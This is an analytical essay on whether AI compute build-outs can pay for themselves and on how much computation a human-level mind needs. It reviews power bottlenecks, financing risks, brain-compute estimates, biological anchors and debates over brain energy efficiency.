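Having no electricity at all is far more expensive. Chips age even in a warehouse, because newer ones keep coming out. If $1 trillion of chips sit unused for a year, investors go that year without a return and have only four years left to get their money back, so the equipment must earn $347 billion a year instead of $264 billion. This has already happened on a smaller scale. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, complained in 2025 of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Lightsource reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it couldn't serve for lack of powered data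 centres.

The delays come from several places at once:

- **Grid connections.** Before a grid operator connects a large power station or data centre, it has to check that the lines and substations can cope, and often has to build new ones. In the United States, about 2 terawatts of power stations and storage are waiting in these queues, though developers will abandon many of the projects.
- **Gas turbines.** A data centre can avoid some of the wait by generating its own power, but GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, has sold nearly all of its output through 2029. Only a handful of companies can cast the blades for the hottest part of a turbine, so adding a factory that assembles turbines doesn't help much by itself.
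- **Transformers**, which change the voltage between the grid and the data centre. The largest take up to five years to arrive. Smaller ones took three to six months before 2020 and now take one to two years or more. Their makers need a special kind of steel and skilled workers to wind the coils.

Gillin reports that data centres worldwide are on track to double their electricity use by 2030, to about as much as Japan uses. US data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and one projection has that share tripling by 2028. Local opposition could also slow construction. In a survey Gillin cites, three quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

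None of this makes a 26-gigawatt cluster physically impossible, since it would need only about 2% of American generating capacity. OpenAI has announced plans for a campus in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, nearly a third of that size, but the first 800 megawatts aren't expected until 2028. Power shortages will probably delay the largest clusters by years and make them harder to pay for.

### A small share of a very large wage bill

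The usual reply is that these sums are small compared with what the world pays for work. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and a little over half of that, or about $60 trillion, pays for labour. The $264 billion in the example is about 0.4% of that $60 trillion. An industry that bought $1 trillion of equipment every year would need about 2%.

Even the whole build-out that Patel forecasts would need revenue equal to only a small share of world labour income. He expects AI-related capital spending of about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, including power stations and grid equipment. If everything bought with that money were in use at once and wore out in five years, it would have to earn $2.9 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of world labour income. Power stations last much longer than five years, so the actual figure would be lower. A machine that could do virtually all intellectual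 work better than people would surely be useful for more than a twentieth of that work. Its owners could also sell things that no amount of labour can produce today.

The weak point is the price, because AI companies earn what customers pay them, which may be much less than the wages the AI replaces. If an AI charges a tenth of what a person does, then earning $264 billion means doing work that now costs $2.6 trillion in wages, before counting running costs. To earn $1.32 trillion a year, it would have to do more than a fifth of the world's paid work. How AI's prices compare with people's varies a lot from task to task.

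Competition is already pushing prices down. According to Deutsche Bank, the price of AI of a given quality has nearly halved every quarter for three years, which makes it about 13 times cheaper each year. To earn the same revenue a year later, a developer therefore has to sell 13 times as much of the same service or offer something better. Cox expects the price of intelligence could approach the cost of the computing behind it. In that case, most of the profit would go to companies with things a model can't copy, such as private data, licences and land.

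When several companies have similar models, each gains by cutting its price as long as customers still cover the cost of running the model. If prices fall to that level, nothing is left to cover the fixed cost of training. A technology can therefore be worth far more to society than it cost and still ruin the companies that paid for it. Over five years in the 1990s, telecom companies spent more than $444 billion on cables and switches. The price of bandwidth then fell by 55% a year and many of the companies went bankrupt, but the internet grew on their cables for two decades. AI investors have less reason for comfort, because a fibre-optic cable is still useful after twenty years and a GPU almost certainly isn't.

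Prices fall to running costs only if there is enough competition. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects those two companies to outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each chip. With most of the world's computing power, they could keep prices well above cost. His figures for Anthropic suggest that, so far, the best models are scarce enough to be very profitable to run. The models that have become cheap are mainly older and weaker ones.

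### If lenders stop first

Investors can be right about the technology and still fail because they run out of money. Of Patel's $11 trillion, about $6 trillion could come from the technology companies' own operations, which leaves over $5 trillion to borrow. The five largest companies have also signed $1.09 trillion of data-centre leases that haven't started yet. Reuters reported that Nvidia would support OpenAI's lease in Ohio with up to $105 billion of credit. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would lose a customer and have to cover OpenAI's debts at the same time.

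Lenders may have to wait a long time. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank expects companies to need "a number of years" to build AI into their work properly (Rogelberg, 2026, *AI's productivity gains are years away*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins at seven of the largest technology companies had risen from about 15% to 25% since early 2023, while those at the rest of the large American companies had stayed at around 10%. Any large gains to AI's customers had not shown up in their margins. Slok warned of a "painful repricing" if investors expect returns too soon.

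An index of semiconductor shares fell 17% in a single week in November 2026, and Nvidia's shares ended the month down 34% since the start of the quarter, according to 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！德意志银行：2027年全球增速小幅升至3.5%* (2026). The article summarises Deutsche Bank's outlook for 2027, in which the bank questions how much of the demand for computing comes from real end users. The bank considers smaller cloud companies vulnerable because they have large debts and depend on a few customers and suppliers.

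But predictions that the money was about to run out have been wrong before. In September 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts warned that the boom was unsustainable because spending couldn't "remain parabolic", as Fortune reported. The five companies then roughly doubled their spending.

A halt to borrowing would also hurt AI progress less than it hurt investors. If spending stopped growing but didn't fall, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year on the DeepMind estimates, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of 12. A collapse in spending would do more damage, partly because chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better. But existing models would survive, because a bankrupt developer's creditors could sell the model weights.

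### Buyers who don't need a profit

States sometimes pay for technology without expecting any revenue. The American government spent over $30 billion in today's money on the first atomic bombs and $309 billion on Apollo. Deutsche Bank's $900 billion cluster would cost about as much as the annual US defence budget of $917 billion, which is probably too much for any government in peacetime. The cluster's 2030 price of $200 billion would be less than two thirds of what Apollo cost. States can also usually borrow at lower interest rates than companies. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% reduces the yearly payment on $1 trillion of equipment from $264 billion to $231 billion.

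Reid points out that many governments already have debts they can't sustain, and higher interest rates would make those debts worse. Money alone doesn't get turbines built sooner, although a government can order manufacturers to serve it first. Still, a government that valued a military lead at more than $200 billion would consider the cluster worth its price even if it earned nothing.

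## How much computation a human-level mind needs

Deutsche Bank's figure of $900 billion for a cluster rests on a guess that training an AGI takes 10^30 FLOP. Brains are the only working examples of general intelligence, so most attempts to improve on such guesses begin by estimating how much computation a brain does. This estimate is a speed, in FLOP/s, and indicates what hardware could run a human-level mind. Producing such a mind takes far more computation, measured as a total number of FLOP.

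For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing speed required. He concluded that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance, that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. These figures assume the right software and ample memory. They are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum may be much lower.

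### Counting synapses

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass from one cell to the next at synapses. The most common method of estimating the brain's computation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of a spike.

Bostrom calculated his upper estimate in 1998 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. *Brain limits*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, uses twice as many synapses but only about 10 impulses per second.

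Both firing rates are probably too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body does. He therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

If we keep Bostrom's synapses and correct the firing rate, the sum becomes

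5 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 2 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s.

One of the two operations adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The other allows for learning, which changes that strength. Carlsmith's range comes from varying all three numbers. The low end, 10^13 operations per second, assumes 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike. The high end, 10^17, assumes 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 operations per spike.

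The number of operations is the hardest of the three to defend. The calculation above counts operations only when a synapse receives a spike. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. Individual neurons may also do complicated processing. In one study, an artificial network trained to imitate a very detailed model of a single neuron needed about 10 million operations per millisecond. If every neuron in the brain needed that many, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

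But counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually performs. Counting a brain's parts may overestimate its computation in a similar way. Neurons are unreliable, so many of them often carry the same information, and about ten variables can capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, though he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored lower figures too.

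### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina, whose job engineers already knew how to do, instead of counting synapses. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10^6 × 10, or 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom used this as his lower estimate. It allows each neuron only 1,000 operations per second, which he thought programmers could achieve by replacing groups of a thousand neurons with a single efficient module.

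Neuroscientists now know that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It also anticipates motion, adjusts to different light levels and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times his figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

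Carlsmith treats these higher numbers as weak evidence because the researchers who built the networks weren't trying to make them small. A program that recognises a thousand kinds of object in larger colour images uses roughly 10^10 FLOP/s, and it probably does some of the retina's work and much that the retina can't do.

The factor for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain too. By mass or volume, the brain is between 4,000 and 100,000 times as large as the retina, but by number of synapses it is up to a million times as large. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain. If learning takes a lot of computation, an estimate scaled up from the retina leaves out most of that computation.

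### Energy and communication

The brain's energy supply gives a rough upper limit on its computation. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough to match it. Neither assumption follows from the laws of physics, but both are very plausible, because a single spike uses at least ten billion times the Landauer limit and the brain shows no sign of the extreme efficiency needed to violate them.

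Measuring the brain's communication gives a less consistent answer. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the brain as a network and estimates that signals cross roughly 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 connections between neurons each second, ignoring signals inside neurons. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each crossing per second they could manage on a similar test. If brains have the same ratio, they perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

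Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, suggested comparing the brain with a V100 chip instead. By his rough estimate, nearby neurons exchange about 10^11 bytes per second, a tenth of what the chip reads from its memory. If the brain also does no more computation than the chip, it does 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two comparisons give results that differ by a factor of at least 100, mostly because the ratio of arithmetic to communication varies widely between computers. There is little reason to think that the brain's ratio matches that of any particular computer.

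### Copying a brain in detail

A brain emulation has to reproduce one particular brain, so its programmers can't replace the brain's methods with better ones whenever they like. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation that estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed for the arithmetic |
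|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10^18 | About 440 |
| Metabolome | Chemicals inside the cells | 10^25 | 4.4 billion |
| Protein complexes | The state of each cluster of proteins | 10^27 | 440 billion |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 4 × 10^27 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to be somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computation required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a very simple model, a circuit that records only which neurons are firing and follows fixed rules to work out which fire next. They think it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and it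 couldn't learn, because nothing in it could change the rules.

Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows that more computing power would not solve the main problem in simulating a nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986. Even with a detailed neuron model that takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, simulating all of them needs less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which a phone can easily manage. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

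Researchers don't fully understand how brain cells work. They can't record all the signals that reach a neuron at once, and they don't know what most of the brain's circuits do. Better recordings might not be enough. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from their field to a simulated 1970s computer chip. They could observe everything in the chip, but the methods failed to explain how it processed information.

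In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections doesn't show how each synapse changes as the animal learns. Emulation still looks like a much slower route to human-level AI than training, so the very large numbers in the lower half of the table matter only if training fails.

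### Raising a mind and evolving one

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

People have to learn as well. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and takes 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to become a skilled adult, its upbringing takes

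10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

With Carlsmith's full range of speeds, the answer is anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26.

This leaves out everything a baby is born with. Evolution supplied the brain's learning rules and starting structure, and finding them took an immense amount of trial and error. They must be fairly compact, because the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify 10^14 synapses one by one. Engineers might therefore be able to write them as a short program, but only if they can find them without repeating evolution's search.

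Evolution's total computation is so much larger than a lifetime's because it includes every animal that ever lived, most of them tiny worms. Suppose that 10^21 nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, have been alive at any one time for 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10^16 seconds. Each has about 7,000 connections, so at one spike per second and one operation per spike, each performs a little under 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the population, the time and the rate per worm gives about 10^41 FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the total at 10^45 FLOP.

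Running 10^41 operations on B200 chips would take as much energy as the world uses in roughly 70 million years, so engineers would need methods that require far less computation.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used these comparisons to forecast when someone could train a human-level system. Her report, usually known as *Biological Anchors*, considered several possible amounts of training computation, from that of one human lifetime to that of the whole of evolution.

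Between those extremes, she imagined using methods like today's to train a network about as powerful as a brain. The computation needed then depends on how long the system has to work before it gets feedback. Suppose the network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 practice episodes, about one for each synapse. If an episode lasts one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If it lasts a day, training takes about 10^34, and if it lasts a year, about 3 × 10^36.

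Cotra gave each anchor a weight and calculated when growth in effective compute would reach it. Her central estimate fell in the 2050s. By 2022 she had brought it forward to 2040.

According to Alexander's retrospective, Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices. Her big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would increase effective compute by only about 30% a year, when they have tripled it annually. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to train a system to match AlexNet, from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

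She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at her rate and about 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model in 2025, the forecast moved to 2030.

### Birds, aeroplanes and brains

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the whole method of estimating from the brain was unsound. In his view, brains and computers work so differently that the computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much a computer needs. He also expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of method rather than a smooth improvement in existing ones. Similarly, extra material would not have let an engineer build an aeroplane in 1900, because nobody yet knew how.

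In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) still used Cotra's thirty-year median as an example of bad forecasting. One commenter agreed that the median was too long but argued that biological anchors, though a bad way to predict AGI, were better than the other approaches that had been tried. This defence assumes that natural and artificial devices which do similar jobs tend to differ in efficiency by a fairly steady factor. If so, the brain gives at least a rough idea of how much computation a machine needs. The same commenter conceded that the evidence for this pattern was an eight-page document with few examples, and that it was hard to see why the pattern should hold.

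Alexander considers Yudkowsky half right. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but the new kind of method he expected hasn't appeared, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as she expected.

The corrected model's plausible date supports the anchors less than it seems to. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The date depends mostly on how fast effective compute grows, which has nothing to do with biology. So the date doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection to the comparison itself, and we can't know how far off the anchors were until a system reaches human level.

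### Where the machines of 2026 stand

The largest training runs already test the lowest anchor to some extent, because they use something like 200 to 600 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing. Developers rarely publish how much computation their newest models took, so this range comes from two estimates. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the computation in the largest runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, which implies about 2 × 10^26 now. Working backwards at the same rate from Epoch AI's projection of 10^29 in 2030 gives 6 × 10^26. Both estimates also exceed the 10^26 that follows from Carlsmith's highest speed.

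Better algorithms widen the gap. If they have tripled effective compute each year since 2020, one of today's largest runs achieves what would have taken at least 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. So a lifetime's worth of computation was clearly not enough with those methods, or AI would have matched people at everything by now. The day-long episodes in the illustration above would need almost five more orders of magnitude, which is between four and five years of growth at the recent rate.

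Existing hardware is fast enough to run a human-level mind, by Carlsmith's estimates. A single B200 does 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, more than twice his central figure, and about 44 of them match his highest. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and Japan's Fugaku was doing about 4 × 10^17 by 2020.

He was wrong to expect speed to be a harder requirement than memory. He based this on computers in 1998, which had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A B200 has about 190 billion bytes, less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second. If each synapse takes one byte, storing a brain takes 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, which would fill between 500 and 5,000 of these chips, so Dettmers is right to emphasize memory here. The cost per mind could still be modest, because 500 chips can do enough arithmetic for about a thousand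 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If those minds were copies, they could share most of what was in memory, though each would need some of its own.

AI developers have enough hardware to run a human-level mind, and they train models with more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime. But AI systems still differ from people in two ways that affect cost. They are less reliable, and the best models averaged 86% on easy questions that they had to answer correctly every time. They also learn from far more data. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, nearly 70,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn by looking and doing, and no person knows as many subjects and languages as the models do.

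How much this inefficiency matters depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many, but a computer can play them quickly and score each one as soon as it ends. Extra computation can therefore make up for inefficient learning in Go, but it helps much less in tasks where feedback takes months, such as managing a café.

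## Brains and chips compared by energy and price

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a computer needs 10^15 FLOP/s to match it, which is Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain gets the equivalent of

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

The number of operations a chip can perform per joule depends on how many bits each number has. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers. The chip can draw up to 2,300 watts (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). At that power, the rated speeds work out to 1.7 × 10^12, 7.6 × 10^12 and 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, respectively.

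The 8-bit figure is probably the fairest, because measurements in one part of the brain suggest a synapse stores its strength with about 5 bits of precision. By that figure, the brain is about 7 times as efficient as the chip. The company also advertises 50 × 10^15 operations per second for inference, but the chip reaches that speed only by skipping multiplications by zero. Chu and colleagues say many engineers doubt this technique will work well.

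The result changes completely across Carlsmith's range:

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 3.5 times better | Chip 15 times better | Chip 30 times better |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | Brain 3 times better | Chip 1.5 times better | Chip 3 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 29 times better | Brain 7 times better | Brain 3 times better |
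| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | Brain 290 times better | Brain 66 times better | Brain 33 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 2,900 times better | Brain 660 times better | Brain 330 times better |

The common claim that brains are a million times more efficient than computers would be true of Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic only if matching a brain took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 1,500 times the top of the range.

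### Cooling, idle chips and twenty years of food

A chip also needs other processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. If every chip drew its full 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip would remain for everything else, so the chips presumably run at lower power and may be somewhat slower than the ratings above.

Idle capacity makes a bigger difference. Dan Fu estimates that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. At 2,500 watts and a fifth of its 8-bit speed, a Rubin chip performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which increases the brain's efficiency advantage from 7 times to 36 times.

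But a brain needs a body, and an adult body uses about 100 watts day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so each hour of work takes about 440 watt-hours of food energy. Twenty years of upbringing at 100 watts takes another 17,500 kilowatt-hours, or 220 watt-hours per hour of work over a 40-year career. The total is 660 watt-hours, 33 times what the brain itself uses in an hour. Counted this way, a person performs 1.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, almost the same as the partly idle chip.

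Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned twenty years of food and the 100 billion people whose evolution and discoveries made today's people possible. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a trained model and a trained person each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

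For short questions, ChatGPT may well use less energy than a person. In 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in 12 seconds. If a person would need five minutes to write an equally good answer, ChatGPT uses less energy. However, Altman's figure is older than GPT-5, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single query.

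The comparison should also include the energy used in training. The largest training runs now take roughly 2 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On Rubin chips running at a fifth of their 8-bit speed, that would use 40 to 120 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as the food that about 2,300 to 6,800 people eat while growing up. This is a lot for one model, but very little per person when divided among the hundreds of millions who might use it. Counting Altman's 100 billion ancestors doesn't favor either brains or chips, because AI models also learned from what those people wrote.

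Gizmodo reported that the remark was badly received online. *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings. His objection concerns the values behind the comparison and doesn't affect the arithmetic. A more practical problem is that people eat and grow up whether or not anyone builds a data centre. Counting the energy in their food helps compare the efficiency of people and AI, but it doesn't reduce the extra electricity that AI needs.

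Takahashi and Hayashi argue that efficiency comparisons mean little unless researchers state which energy they have counted. In the examples above, counting the chip's overheads multiplies the brain's advantage by five, and counting the person's body and childhood removes it. The average American uses energy of all kinds, including fuel for cars and heating, at a rate of about 9,000 watts, and counting all of it would make people look far less efficient than chips.

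### Why the hungrier machine can be cheaper

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent per hour. Brains run on food, which is more expensive. If 2,400 kilocalories cost $10, the brain's share is about 7 cents an hour. The Rubin's 2,500 watts cost 25 cents an hour at the same electricity price.

The hardware costs far more than the electricity, as with Deutsche Bank's $900 billion cluster. At that cluster's price of $115,000 per chip, the hardware costs about $3.50 an hour per chip over five years, including a 10% return for investors. Dylan Patel's estimate of $10 to $15 million a year for a megawatt of computing works out to a similar $2.90 to $4.30 an hour for each 2,500 watts. Cloud companies also want a profit and can't rent out every chip all the time, so $5 an hour is a reasonable guess at the rental price. They have charged roughly $3 to $6 an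 hour for the previous generation of chips.

| | Energy cost per hour of work | Total cost per hour | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on $200,000 a year | $1.83 (all food, all year) | $100 | 2% |
| Rented Rubin chip | $0.25 | $5 | 5% |

At a fifth of its 8-bit speed, the chip does 2.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar of rent. An expert's brain does the equivalent of 3.6 × 10^16 per dollar of wages, again assuming 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip therefore does about 70 times as many operations per dollar, although the brain does 36 times as many per joule. Even if matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the expert does only about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar as the chip.

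Human work can use less energy than a machine and still cost more, because wages depend on how scarce a skill is and what else the worker could earn, and hardly at all on how much energy the work takes. Cycling a parcel from London to Edinburgh, for example, would use much less energy than driving it there in a van, but a courier would charge much more to do it.

Cheap operations are useful only with software that can turn them into good work. Operations per joule don't measure that work well, even for chips. Rubin does less than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per joule as the previous generation, but NVIDIA says it produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt when running one large language model. The price of a finished task can therefore change at a very different rate from the price of an operation.

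### Shulman's argument from the electricity bill

80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview from June 2024, begins by comparing what a brain costs to power with what its work is worth. The researcher Carl Shulman asks what would happen if AI merely matched the brain's energy efficiency. A machine that did an expert's work on 20 watts would turn a fifth of a cent of electricity into $100 of labour, a 50,000-fold difference. Its owner and everyone else would want to build more of them, and would continue until competition pushed down the price of the work or they ran out of something needed to build or run the machines.

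The argument is weakest where it assumes brain-like efficiency, because nobody has built a machine that does an expert's whole job on 20 watts. How much this matters depends on what we are using the argument to show.

Energy efficiency hardly affects the cost of replacing one worker. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour in electricity, a fiftieth of an expert's $100 hourly wage. The price of chips is a bigger problem. If the right software existed and the chips ran at a fifth of their 8-bit speed, a human-level mind that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would use less than a third of a Rubin chip and cost about $1.40 an hour to rent. One that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would use 29 chips and cost about $143 an hour, more than the expert, with only $7 of that going to electricity.

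Efficiency matters much more for how many such workers the world could run. Power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, enough for 175 billion machines at 20 watts each but only 175 million at 20 kilowatts. Because machines can run around the clock, those 175 million would work as many hours as about 770 million full-time employees, well short of the 3.6 billion people who work today. Shulman's premise therefore matters most for his predictions of very rapid economic growth and least for whether the first machine would pay.

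### Is the brain near the limit?

Yudkowsky has argued that brains are so wasteful that machines should easily surpass them. He put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional machine of its size could do. The argument goes roughly like this:

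1. A reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, some 50 times the Landauer limit.
2. A wire behaves like a row of tiles a nanometre long, and a signal has to spend up to that much energy on every tile. The result is about 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, close to what engineers measure on real chips. Applied to all the brain's wiring, it gives about 1 watt.
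3. Each synapse multiplies a signal by a stored strength, with a precision of up to about 8 bits. To do this with noisy analogue parts takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10^14 such multiplications a second, the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses.
4. The minimum is therefore 1 or 2 watts, and the brain uses about 10 for this work.

Cannell also thinks the brain's layout is hard to improve on, because each synapse stores a number and computes with it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch its numbers from memory. Reading 10^15 bits from memory chips 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so a single brain-sized network that did this a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts and use $30 of electricity an hour. A thousand copies of the same network could share each reading, which would cut the power to 300 watts per copy.

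*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of the energy argument. Physics allows a machine to recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes a theoretical minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Information can also move any distance without using energy, as it does on a hard drive drifting through space.

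Cannell replied that these savings require reversible computers, which hardly anyone is trying to build, and that the claim applied only to conventional ones. But the original wording often left that out, and Cannell agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. This concession matters a lot for what a superintelligence could eventually invent, but less for what companies can buy in the next ten years.

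The claim about wires held up less well. In a prize contest for the best technical criticisms, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same moment. The wire isn't passing a separate bit from tile to tile, so there is no reason for each tile to use its own minimum energy. Another winner, spxtr, found a counterexample in a catalogue, a 100-metre coaxial cable that loses about 0.9 watts as heat when it receives 1 watt of signal and can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, the cable loses less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the lowest figure Cannell thought possible.

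The example of a cable as thick as a thumb shows that the limit comes from engineering, not thermodynamics. It doesn't show engineers how to improve a chip, because a cable that thick can't fit inside one. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that they were now "much more skeptical".

Others have also doubted that the brain is close to a physical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit, partly because nerves have many moving parts and need redundancy to work reliably. Sandberg calculates a minimum power of around 10^-10 watts for a whole brain, using a simple model of neurons that loses about one bit of information per spike. This is some ten billion times less than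 Cannell's minimum.

Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it would be unreasonable to expect a mind to run on a tenth of a billionth of a watt. The two estimates differ enormously because they disagree about what counts as necessary. Cannell estimates the least energy a machine would need to do everything that synapses and wires do, while Sandberg counts only the information that the network's activity destroys. Neither calculation shows how much of that activity intelligence needs.

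### If Cannell is right

If Cannell is right, superintelligence would arrive more gradually but could still be affordable. AI would reach human level only when conventional chips could improve little further, so a system that redesigned its own hardware couldn't suddenly become a million times more efficient. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell concludes that a jump to far above human level within hours or days is possible but unlikely. This conclusion also assumes that no vastly better algorithm exists, and Cannell admits that the evidence for this is "softer and less quantitative".

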